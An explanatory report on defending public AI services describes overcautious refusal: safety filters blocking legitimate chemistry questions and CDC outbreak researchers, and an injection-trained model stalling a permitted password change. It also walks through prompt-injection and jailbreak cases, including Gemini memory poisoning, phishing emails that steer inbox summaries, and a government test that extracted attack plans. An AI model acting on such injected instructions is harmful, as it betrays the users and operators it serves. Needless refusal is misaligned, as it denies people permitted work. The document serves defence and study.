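# Defending public AI services against manipulation and testing them before people rely on them

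## What a public AI service exposes to attack

A public AI service is a chatbot, assistant or agent that strangers can reach, usually through a website or an app. It generates replies with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one fragment at a time. An agent is a service whose model can also take actions, such as opening web pages or sending messages. The developer trains the model, the operator runs a service built on it, and the user talks to the service. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A bank that pays to use another company's model for its help desk is only an operator.

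Some users of a public AI service will try to make it do things its operator or other users would not want. Well-chosen sentences can be enough to do this, whereas breaking into an ordinary computer system usually requires finding a programming mistake. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government work for Congress, tried to manipulate ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies behind them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that its investigators obtained workable plans for a terrorist attack from all four. Safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit manipulation or misuse, activated on all four services during the test. Following a request from the user to the reply helps explain why they were not enough.

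### The path of a request

Suppose a user connects an assistant to a mailbox and a payment account and asks it to go through the morning's invoices and pay the plumber.

The service starts with an account check, which confirms that the user has logged in and looks up what the account may do and which outside accounts the user has connected. Anyone who registers can enter text here, even if only a name and an email address. An attacker whose account the operator has suspended can register a new one, so a suspension sets the attacker back by roughly the time and money it takes to register again. Somebody else's account is much more useful to an attacker because it gives access to that person's mailbox and money.

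The service places a system prompt before the user's words, in which the operator sets out what the service is for, what it must refuse and which tools it has. Only the operator should be able to write here, but many services also keep notes about each user so that the assistant can take account of earlier conversations, and other people's text can get in through these notes. Ars Technica reported in February 2025 that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used instructions hidden in a document to plant entries in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, where they could take effect later. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed some action by the user and Gemini tells users when its memory changes. An attacker who can write to the system prompt or the stored notes can influence every reply that follows. Even read-only access to the system prompt reveals the operator's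 rules, along with any password or business detail carelessly left in it.

A service is also exposed through the text its users enter. Users can write anything they like, see how the service responds and try again for as long as the operator lets them. GAO submitted its prompts this way. A manipulator might want forbidden information, a refund that the shop's rules exclude, or a look at the system prompt. Users also paste in text they did not write, such as a contract or a forwarded message, so the service receives a stranger's words as part of the user's input.

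To find the invoices, the service has to fetch the morning's emails and add their contents to the text it is assembling. Other services fetch web pages, product reviews, shared files or articles from a company's help pages. This fetched text is probably the service's widest opening to attack, because an attacker can add to it without an account, by sending an email or publishing a page. The attacker stands to gain at the user's expense. For example, a false invoice containing a hidden instruction might get the wrong bank details into the assistant's summary.

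The model now receives the assembled text and continues it. Nobody outside the developer and operator can alter the model itself during a request, although people who publish text that later ends up in training data can influence it more slowly.

In this example the continuation includes a call to a tool. A tool is ordinary software that the model can run by writing a command in a fixed format, for example to search the web, run code or pay money into an account. The tool's result is added to the text, and the model continues from there. So whoever controls what a tool returns, such as the owner of a website that the assistant visits, can write to the model a second time, in the middle of the task. The attacker also gains something different, because a manipulated tool call takes effect in the world before any human has read it.

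Consumers can now buy tools of this sort. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. An attacker who manipulates an agent with this access can make it spend money or write to colleagues in the user's name, and the user may find out only afterwards. The same attack on an assistant that can only talk would produce a bad answer, which the user may or may not believe.

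Users tend to trust the service's reply more than an email from a stranger, so an attacker who can affect the reply can exploit that trust. If the reply can contain links or load outside images, it may also send private data somewhere the attacker can collect it.

Last, the service writes the exchange to a log, which the operator uses to investigate misuse and make repairs. Anyone who supplied text at an earlier stage has, in effect, also written to the log. An attacker who could read the log would see other people's conversations. If the operator has a second model review the logs, an attacker's text can manipulate that model too, just as it can manipulate the model under review.

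### Jailbreaks, injections and leaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who gets what they wanted, so the harm usually falls on a third party who has never used the service. Had the GAO test been a real attack, the victims would have been people in the cities the plans concerned. The developer and operator also suffer damage to their reputations and may face legal action, but these losses are smaller.

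In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text the model reads to make it act against the intent of its operator or user. The injection is direct when the user types the instructions, and the victim is usually the operator. In February 2023, for instance, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its internal guidelines and its codename, "Sydney". The injection is indirect when the instructions come from a third party, through a web page or an email. The victim is then usually the user, who may never see the instructions.

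*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a recent indirect prompt injection analysed by the security company Barracuda. The email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge messages by their sender. It had a password-protected attachment, a conventional phishing method, that would lead to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden instructions that could lead the recipient's AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. A recipient who had overlooked the email might then open it because of the summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it sells protection against such attacks, so the case is better evidence that such emails exist than that they are common.

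Barracuda's other examples, which Mascellino also lists, show that these attacks can harm different people. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details, and the company that paid would lose the money. A job applicant's CV contained hidden instructions for a screening tool to give it top marks, which would harm the employer and, presumably, the other applicants. Instructions in web documentation could get a coding assistant, while writing a program, to add a line that steals login details. That could harm people who use the finished program and have never heard of the assistant.

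The difference between jailbreaks and injections matters for defence, although people often treat them as one thing and some attacks combine them. A jailbreak is an attempt to get something the model should give to nobody, while the request in an injection may be permissible in itself. For example, email assistants normally forward invoices, so the only thing wrong with an injected request to forward one is who made it. A classifier, a model that scores requests or replies for harm so that the service can block harmful ones, may therefore not flag it.

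Either sort of attack can extract confidential data, such as the system prompt, the operator's business records, a user's emails or the passwords stored in a connected account. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's documents and mail. A specially written email could make the assistant leak sensitive information without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw the month before and knew of no customer whose data had leaked. If an attacker had used it, both the user and their employer would have borne the loss.

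### Why the model has no firm boundary

All these attacks rest on one property of language models. The system prompt, the user's text, the retrieved emails and the tool results reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the service has turned into numbers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything so far:

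p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The service picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. This calculation has no separate place for commands. Services put special markers in the sequence to show where the operator's text ends and the user's begins, and developers train their models to give the operator's text more weight. But the markers are themselves tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. The model therefore has a strong tendency to prioritize the operator's instructions, but the software does not enforce that priority.

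The operator of a translation service might instruct a model to translate whatever text follows into French, and that text might contain a sentence ordering the reader to do something else. A human translator would translate the sentence, because it is plainly part of the text rather than the translator's instructions. A model may carry it out instead. It receives both commands in the same sequence, and which one determines the output is a matter of probability.

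Older software had a weakness that looks similar, called SQL injection. A visitor to a website types database commands into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers fix this by rewriting the program to send commands and form entries to the database separately. The database then treats the entry as a surname whatever it contains, so one fix stops every possible wording of the attack.

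Language models cannot be repaired this way because they lack the separate channel. A developer who learns of a successful jailbreak can train the model to refuse it, and the training usually carries over to similar requests, but the developer can only find out how far by testing. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000^20, or 10^100, different twenty-token sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the ones that make sense still include more paraphrases, translations and changes of setting than anyone could check. Unlike a software patch, which removes a fault, retraining lowers the probability of a bad response in one region of this space and leaves the rest more or less unchanged. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection does, and advised organisations to focus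 on reducing the risk and impact of attacks.

Some weaknesses of an AI service can still be fixed, because the software around the model is ordinary software. If the operator removes the payment tool, no prompt can restore it, and if the reply window stops loading outside images, no attacker can use them to send data out. Mascellino reports that Barracuda advises always treating external content as data and keeping it separate from instructions. That is a sound aim for the people who design the surrounding system, but it would be too hopeful to expect the model itself to guarantee this separation.

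### The covert test of spring 2026

GAO's test of jailbreaks is useful because the people who ran it had no stake in the products. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and harm the economy. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), and the agency published its findings on November 18.

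The investigators chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. After discussions with experts, they settled on two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled the platforms A to D so that readers could not tell which company's product had produced which result. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform.

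Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the figure describes only these four sessions, not how long safeguards work in general. The safeguards that were triggered refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, but GAO got past them with techniques it described as common. This may be the report's most uncomfortable finding, because it means the result did not depend on rare skill.

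How well the safeguards worked depends heavily on what one counts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes a discussion between GAO and one of the companies about more than 300 of the agency's prompts. The company's representatives said that a third of the prompts had received harmless answers, another third had been refused, and others had led the model to steer towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at GAO, said that this was almost showing off the safeguards, but that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

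Walsh's argument is stronger, because a service that refuses nearly every harmful request can still fail to stop a persistent attacker who needs only one useful answer. Suppose each harmful request had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is then 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers can learn from refusals, which improves their chances, but the operator can suspend their accounts, which limits the number of attempts.

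To find out whether the plans would work, the investigators did their own research and surveillance and interviewed experts, including, ABC News reports, the commander of a big-city bomb squad. They also worked with experts to decide which parts they could check safely. The experts told GAO that the attacks would have worked. This is a stronger check than judging whether an answer looks dangerous, which is all that many tests of AI models do. Part of the check still necessarily rests on expert judgement rather than trial.

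The four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, replied that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. FedScoop reports that they also generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that the technology cannot stop every harmful use. Anthropic wrote that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that an attacker can defeat any single one of them. It also objected to comparisons between the models. That objection is reasonable because the test used different scenarios and one run per platform, so the results could not support a ranking even if GAO had published the names. The spring test also can't show whether the improvements would change the outcome, which remains unknown.

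GAO's four tests show that determined attempts by people like its investigators can succeed on all four of the most used platforms, but they give only a rough idea of how often. If the tests are treated as a random sample of such attempts, four successes out of four are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 47%, because 0.47 to the fourth power is about 5%. GAO's scenarios did not involve indirect prompt injection, so the tests do not show how well these services resist it.

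It is also unclear how much the platforms added to what a determined person could have done without them. In its web summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and said the danger was how quickly the platforms turned it into a plan, within hours "rather than weeks or months". That is plausible, particularly for somebody without training. But GAO's summary of its results includes no comparison group, such as people given the same task, the same 12 hours and a search engine, so the time saved is only an estimate.

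Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised hearings and says that the threat "is no longer theoretical". Beyond the test, there is some support for this in an ABC News report that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. The companies can say that their safeguards worked most of the time. Both statements may well be true, but a hospital, a bank or a ministry can't decide from them whether to offer such a service to the public. It also needs to know what stops an attacker and how to verify that it works.

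## Filters that read requests and replies

A classifier, which scores text for harm alongside the main model, can stop an attacker. Because it is a separate program, its developer can retrain it without changing the main model. This helps when somebody finds a new jailbreak, or when the developer decides that another subject has become too dangerous to leave unfiltered.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has described two generations of its classifiers in enough detail to follow the method from the first written rule to the final decision. The 2025 version worked but was expensive to run. Most of the engineering for the 2026 version aimed to make the filter harder to fool and then to reduce the running cost.

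### From written rules to a threshold

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of rules in ordinary English, which they called a constitution. It describes what the classifier should block, which in the version for chemical weapons includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. It also describes what the classifier should let through, such as questions about common medicines, household cleaners or high-school chemistry.

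Training examples based on the permitted half improved the classifier's robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. The likely reason is that a classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives chemistry in general a high score. Its developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking ordinary users, which lets more attacks through.

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues generated their examples. They used a language model without safety training to write requests in every category and then replies to them. Another model removed any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to block refusals. Software then produced more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also added ordinary conversations, which came from contractors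 rather than from Claude's users.

The researchers trained the classifier by adjusting a small language model until its scores matched the labels on the examples. A model trained only on general text was a better starting point than one also trained to refuse harmful requests, probably because refusal training teaches a broader definition of harm. For instance, a model trained to refuse may treat all talk of explosives as forbidden when the rules concern only chemical weapons.

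This system had two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the reply, and it has to do so while the main model is still producing it, because services show replies a few words at a time. After every token it estimates

p(the complete reply is harmful | the reply so far)

and the service cuts the reply off the first time this estimate passes a set threshold. Text that the user has already seen can't be taken back, so the classifier has to react early. In a check on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found 117 in which the user would have seen harmful information before the cut.

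Choosing the threshold means deciding how many false refusals to accept for each attack caught. In principle the best threshold follows from two costs. Let h be the cost of letting a harmful reply through, c the cost of refusing a legitimate request, and p the probability that this exchange is harmful. Blocking is then the better choice when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + h)

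If a missed harmful reply is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, the service should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In practice, nobody knows h precisely, and a classifier's score only roughly estimates the true probability. Sharma and colleagues instead set limits on false refusals, tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. For example, the filter could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

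The developers set the first prototype's threshold with only attackers in mind, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. For the later version, they expanded the rules describing permitted content, retuned the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

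The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In the cost estimate, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, including earlier conversation and documents, and about 600 tokens of output. The classifiers had to read nearly all of this again, even for routine requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

### Why a reply needs its request

Each of the two classifiers in the 2025 system saw only part of the conversation, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this. A reply such as "Yes, twice as much of the second one" might be about paint or poison, depending on the request. A reply can also look innocent because the request has given its words a special meaning. The request itself may look innocent if its purpose becomes clear only when the model begins to answer.

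Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then keeps scoring the whole exchange as the reply grows. They didn't need to train a new model, because their existing input classifier worked well in this role. The service stores the calculations for the request, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess 19,000 tokens every time a few more words of the reply arrive.

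Human attackers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the 2025 pair of classifiers it replaced. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power because a larger model read the replies.

### Looking twice only when necessary

Most people who use a public assistant ask about recipes, essays or code, so checking all of those exchanges closely is mostly wasted effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a smaller classifier to score every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade.

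The smaller classifier can flag text much more readily than a filter working alone, because its false alarms use only a little computing time and users don't notice them. Its misses matter far more, since the larger classifier checks only what the smaller one flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had on file.

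A short calculation shows where the money goes. Count the cost of running the larger classifier on every exchange as 1. The smaller one costs about a third as much and escalates about 10% of the traffic, so the total is

0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The cascade uses less than half as much compute as the larger classifier alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute (0.333 / 0.433), so even if the second stage used none, the total would fall only from 0.433 to 0.333.

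Cunningham and colleagues measured a larger saving, a 5.4-fold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, but only part of it came from the cascade. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software had already cut computation to a third. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 calculated from the round numbers, perhaps because the exchanges it escalates are longer than average.

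OpenAI also uses a two-step filter, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but its first step works differently. In GPT-5, a fast classifier checks only whether an exchange is about biology, and a slower one then examines those that are. Topic is easier to judge than intent, but sorting by topic also sends harmless exchanges, such as students' biology homework, to the slower classifier.

### Reading the model's own activity

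The first stage does most of the computation, so the next reduction had to come from there. Cunningham and colleagues found a first stage that adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the main model has already made.

As the main model processes each token, every one of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model needs them to choose the next token, and after that the service normally throws them away. An activation probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. For the token at position t it computes

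z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations from all the layers, laid end to end, and W is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b, to get a score z(t). The second line turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 3 becomes 95%, and a score of −3 becomes 5%. Training finds the W and b that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

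For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small language model with four billion parameters as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

The probe measures how strongly a new exchange produces the combinations of activations that accompanied harmful exchanges in the training examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, likens what the probe picks up to the model's "gut intuitions", a comparison that goes further than the mathematics supports.

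A plain probe of this sort raises too many false alarms, because a single odd token can send the score up for a moment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on the average of the last 16 scores:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens in a row score −2 and the next one scores 8. By itself, the 8 would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average over all 16 tokens is (8 − 30) / 16 = −1.375, which means a probability of about 20%. If the conversation has turned to something dangerous, the following tokens will also score high and the average will soon rise. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the probe keeps a running average in which old scores fade gradually, because this requires storing only one number.

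They also changed what the training penalises. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before anyone can know how the exchange will end. For example, two conversations might open with the same harmless question about household cleaners, after which one stays harmless and the other moves on to poison gas. Every token of the second conversation is labelled "harmful", including the opening question. If every token counts equally, the probe makes the smallest error on the shared opening by giving it a 50% chance of harm, and it would then give that score to everyone who asks the same question.

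The remedy is to weight the error at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates that part of the conversation:

weight(t) = e^(z̄(t)) / (the sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens in the exchange)

A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. In the harmful conversation, nearly all the weight falls on the dangerous part, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In the harmless conversation, a high score at any point gets most of the weight, so the penalty is heavy. This suits the service's use of the probe, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a reply. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and it did best with both.

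In the finished system the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the service calls in an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and with a threshold of zero the reply would continue. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the score is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55, and the service would stop the reply. Including the probe's score, rather than leaving the decision to the classifier alone, helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

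The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of the traffic, so the total compute is 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, counting the computing cost of the 2025 design as 100:

| System | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
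| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost fell from 27.8 to 3.5, almost exactly an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees well with the arithmetic. Anthropic puts the final system's added cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. An added cost that small is no longer much of a reason for a developer to do without a filter.

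The refusal figures are harder to compare. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05% for the final one. The 0.38% was the increase over the main model's own refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% in the table comes from a later rebuild of the original design, and the drop from that figure is just under a third. The final system refuses somewhat more than the cascade before it. The four systems also guarded different models, and the last figure comes from a month when the filter ran on real traffic without its decisions taking effect. Small differences between the rows may therefore reflect what people happened to ask.

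Only a company that runs the model itself can access the activations a probe needs, so a bank that rents a model for its help desk cannot add its own probe. The bank can instead run a text classifier on requests and replies, or rely on whatever the developer provides. A probe trained on one model's activations does not work on another's, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

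### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and for most individual users it is. For the service as a whole it looks different. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day. A filter that flags 0.05% of them blocks 5,000. Suppose also that 10 of the 10 million are truly harmful. Even if the filter catches every one of them, the share of its blocks that are right is

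10 / 5,000 = 0.2%

The other 4,990 people had a legitimate reason to ask. If the filter misses some of the 10, the share is lower still.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how many harmful requests a service receives, which nobody outside the company knows. If it receives 1,000 a day, up to 20% of the blocks could be correct. But for something as rare as a serious attempt to build a chemical weapon, the share will almost unavoidably be low. Even a filter ten times as selective, blocking only 500 exchanges a day, would be wrong at least 49 times out of 50. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

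Anthropic's two accounts define the 0.05% slightly differently. Its summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues count every query the system flagged. The two figures are practically the same if harmful queries are as rare as in this example, but they would differ if many people were testing the filter for fun.

Even with 499 false refusals for each correct one, the filter is worth having if preventing one harmful reply matters more than sparing 499 people an unnecessary refusal. That is clearly true for real help with a weapon that could kill thousands but not for a rude limerick, so it makes sense to reserve filters this strict for the gravest harms. The comparison slightly overstates the filter's benefit, because a blocked attacker can try again and ten blocks will usually prevent fewer than ten harms.

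A single flag is also very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. In this example, an operator who closed accounts at the first flag would close 499 innocent customers' accounts for every guilty one. Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence, although a toxicologist's legitimate questions will also trigger them.

### The experts who get refused

False refusals mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the harmless chemistry questions in a general exam set and 26.05% of those in a graduate-level set. Among chemistry questions that people had actually asked chatbots, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the main model refused on its own. That 3.4-point increase is about nine times the increase the researchers measured in general traffic.

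Some of these errors should become less common as classifiers improve. When Sharma and colleagues built larger classifiers and held their resistance to attack constant, errors on difficult chemistry generally fell. This suggests that the smaller classifiers had learned too little chemistry to identify harmless questions. Methods that use less computation may make more of these errors, though, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

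Better classifiers cannot solve the rest of the problem, because some legitimate and illegitimate requests are word for word the same, and a filter that has only the text cannot distinguish a drug company from a poisoner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of legitimate work that could prompt such requests. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

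A filter may block people who are protecting the public. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, mentions that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They were working with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a family of viruses that people usually catch from rodents. The article, published in July, does not identify the outbreak or the filter. The outbreak may have been the one aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius, which Stobbe (2026) covered in May in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*.

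A single sentence in a news story isn't enough to establish how long the block lasted or whether it delayed anything. Still, the figures above make this kind of error likely, and it shows a problem with treating c, the harm from a false refusal, as a constant. A student who gets no answer about viruses is annoyed, but a disease investigator in the middle of an outbreak may have no use for the answer a week later.

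One way to reduce that drawback is to give the user something better than a refusal. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But Anthropic had deliberately made them so broad that almost every question about biology went to the older model, including many that were very probably harmless. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months.

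In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier's boundary using Sharma and colleagues' method. It rewrote the rules with expert advice, spelling out harmless uses in detail, then generated new examples and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about their symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic also said the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses), but gave no figure for how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient threshold.

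### Checking the person instead of the text

When two people can send the same words for opposite purposes, the service has to learn something about who is sending them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that vet users and loosen the filters for those who pass.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The program is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. The models may then give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but they still refuse anything associated with weapons, and OpenAI keeps monitoring for abuse.

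Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in May 2025. It manually checked whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with company policy and protected information well enough. It has since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the most capable model for such work is available only to vetted organisations.

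The company's parallel programme for computer security gives an idea of what applying involves. Anthropic asks for details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of their security work, and a formal statement about their security controls. It aims to reply within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply too, but only for the Defense Access tier. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

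Vetting addresses the problem that no classifier can solve. It probably works well for a hospital or a drug company with a legal department, but it helps less for a doctoral student, a small laboratory abroad or anyone who suddenly needs access. If approval in biology takes as long as the target for computer security, an outbreak team blocked by the filter on a Monday might not hear back until Wednesday of the following week. Public health agencies would benefit from applying before they need access.

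The scheme also creates accounts worth stealing, because anyone who logs in as an approved virologist gets that virologist's filters. Anthropic therefore examines applicants' information security as well as their intentions, and it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

### Which harms the filters cover

A classifier of this kind covers the subjects in its rules and very little else. For example, the rules that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons list other harmful activities as permitted, including making a bomb, counterfeiting money and hacking into a power grid. They did this to teach the classifier the limits of its subject, and relied on the main model's own training to handle those other activities.

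Two of those subjects are close to the scenarios in GAO's test, which concerned a homemade bomb and an attack on the electrical grid. A classifier trained on these rules should let such requests through, however well it works. The filters on the four platforms GAO tested in 2026 may have had quite different rules, but an operator who hears that a model has a robust classifier should still ask which subjects it was trained to block.

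The systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's filters also cover cyberattacks, a much wider range of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's replies in bulk to train a competing one. The method could extend to other subjects, since a developer can write new rules and generate new examples. It is best suited to harms that are visible in the text and serious enough to justify hundreds of false refusals for each correct one. It is less suited to fraud, because a good imitation of a bank's letter contains the same sentences as a real one.

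An exchange classifier also evaluates only one conversation at a time. Someone who splits a project across many conversations or accounts may never send anything that scores high. Anthropic cites attacks that span many requests as one reason it stores all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days. A company can search stored records for patterns that no single exchange contains.

These filters do little against indirect prompt injection, because an injected request to forward an invoice has nothing to do with weapons or hacking and so scores low. To prevent such attacks, the developer has to train the main model to treat instructions differently according to where they come from, and the operator has to limit what the assistant can do in case the training fails.

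## Training the assistant to resist manipulation and limiting what it can do

The assistant that pays the plumber from the morning's invoices might also find an email from a stranger. It looks like a delivery notice but contains hidden instructions to send £900 to the stranger's account. Training the model and limiting what the assistant can do could each help stop that payment.

### What training and marking change

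Refusal training makes a model turn down forbidden requests. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model until refusing is its most likely reply to similar requests. Too much refusal training makes the model refuse harmless requests as well. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies of jailbreaks and defences, and tested nine defences of various sorts on 11 models. Some defences made models worse at ordinary tasks, and some turned safe replies into harmful ones. A low attack success rate could also be misleading, because models sometimes failed to carry out a disguised request even though they hadn't recognised it as harmful.

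Refusal training doesn't protect against the stranger's email, because the request itself is acceptable and only its source is wrong. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues described training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from emails or web pages comes last. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranked one.

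Marking changes only the model's input. One version, called spotlighting, encodes fetched text or puts special characters around it to make its origin clearer. Another repeats the user's request after the fetched text. Marking costs very little, and an operator who rents a model can do it without the developer's help, but it works only if the model responds to the marks.

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks. In a method called SecAlign++, each example contains a planted instruction and two replies, one that carries on with the user's task and one that obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second.

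This training can teach a model to distrust everything it fetches. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was told to change a user's password without further help. The change required a verification code, which the model could fetch with its tools. The original model fetched the code and changed the password, but after training against injections, the model stopped and asked the user for the code. The training had repeatedly penalised acting on directions in fetched text and had given the model much less practice with directions it should follow.

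### RAISED: copying the model's own undisturbed behaviour

Dhouib and colleagues designed their method, also called RAISED, to avoid this side effect. They assume that the original model already behaves well on untampered input, so training only has to make it behave the same way when someone has tampered with the input.

The original model first writes its own exercises, each with a small simulated world containing working tools, a user's request and a program that checks whether the request has been fulfilled. Many of these exercises can be completed only by following legitimate guidance in a tool's output, such as a notice that a booking still needs confirming. The model then attempts the exercises. For each attempt that Dhouib and colleagues keep, the model acts as the attacker and writes instructions to plant in some of the tool outputs, without access to the user's request.

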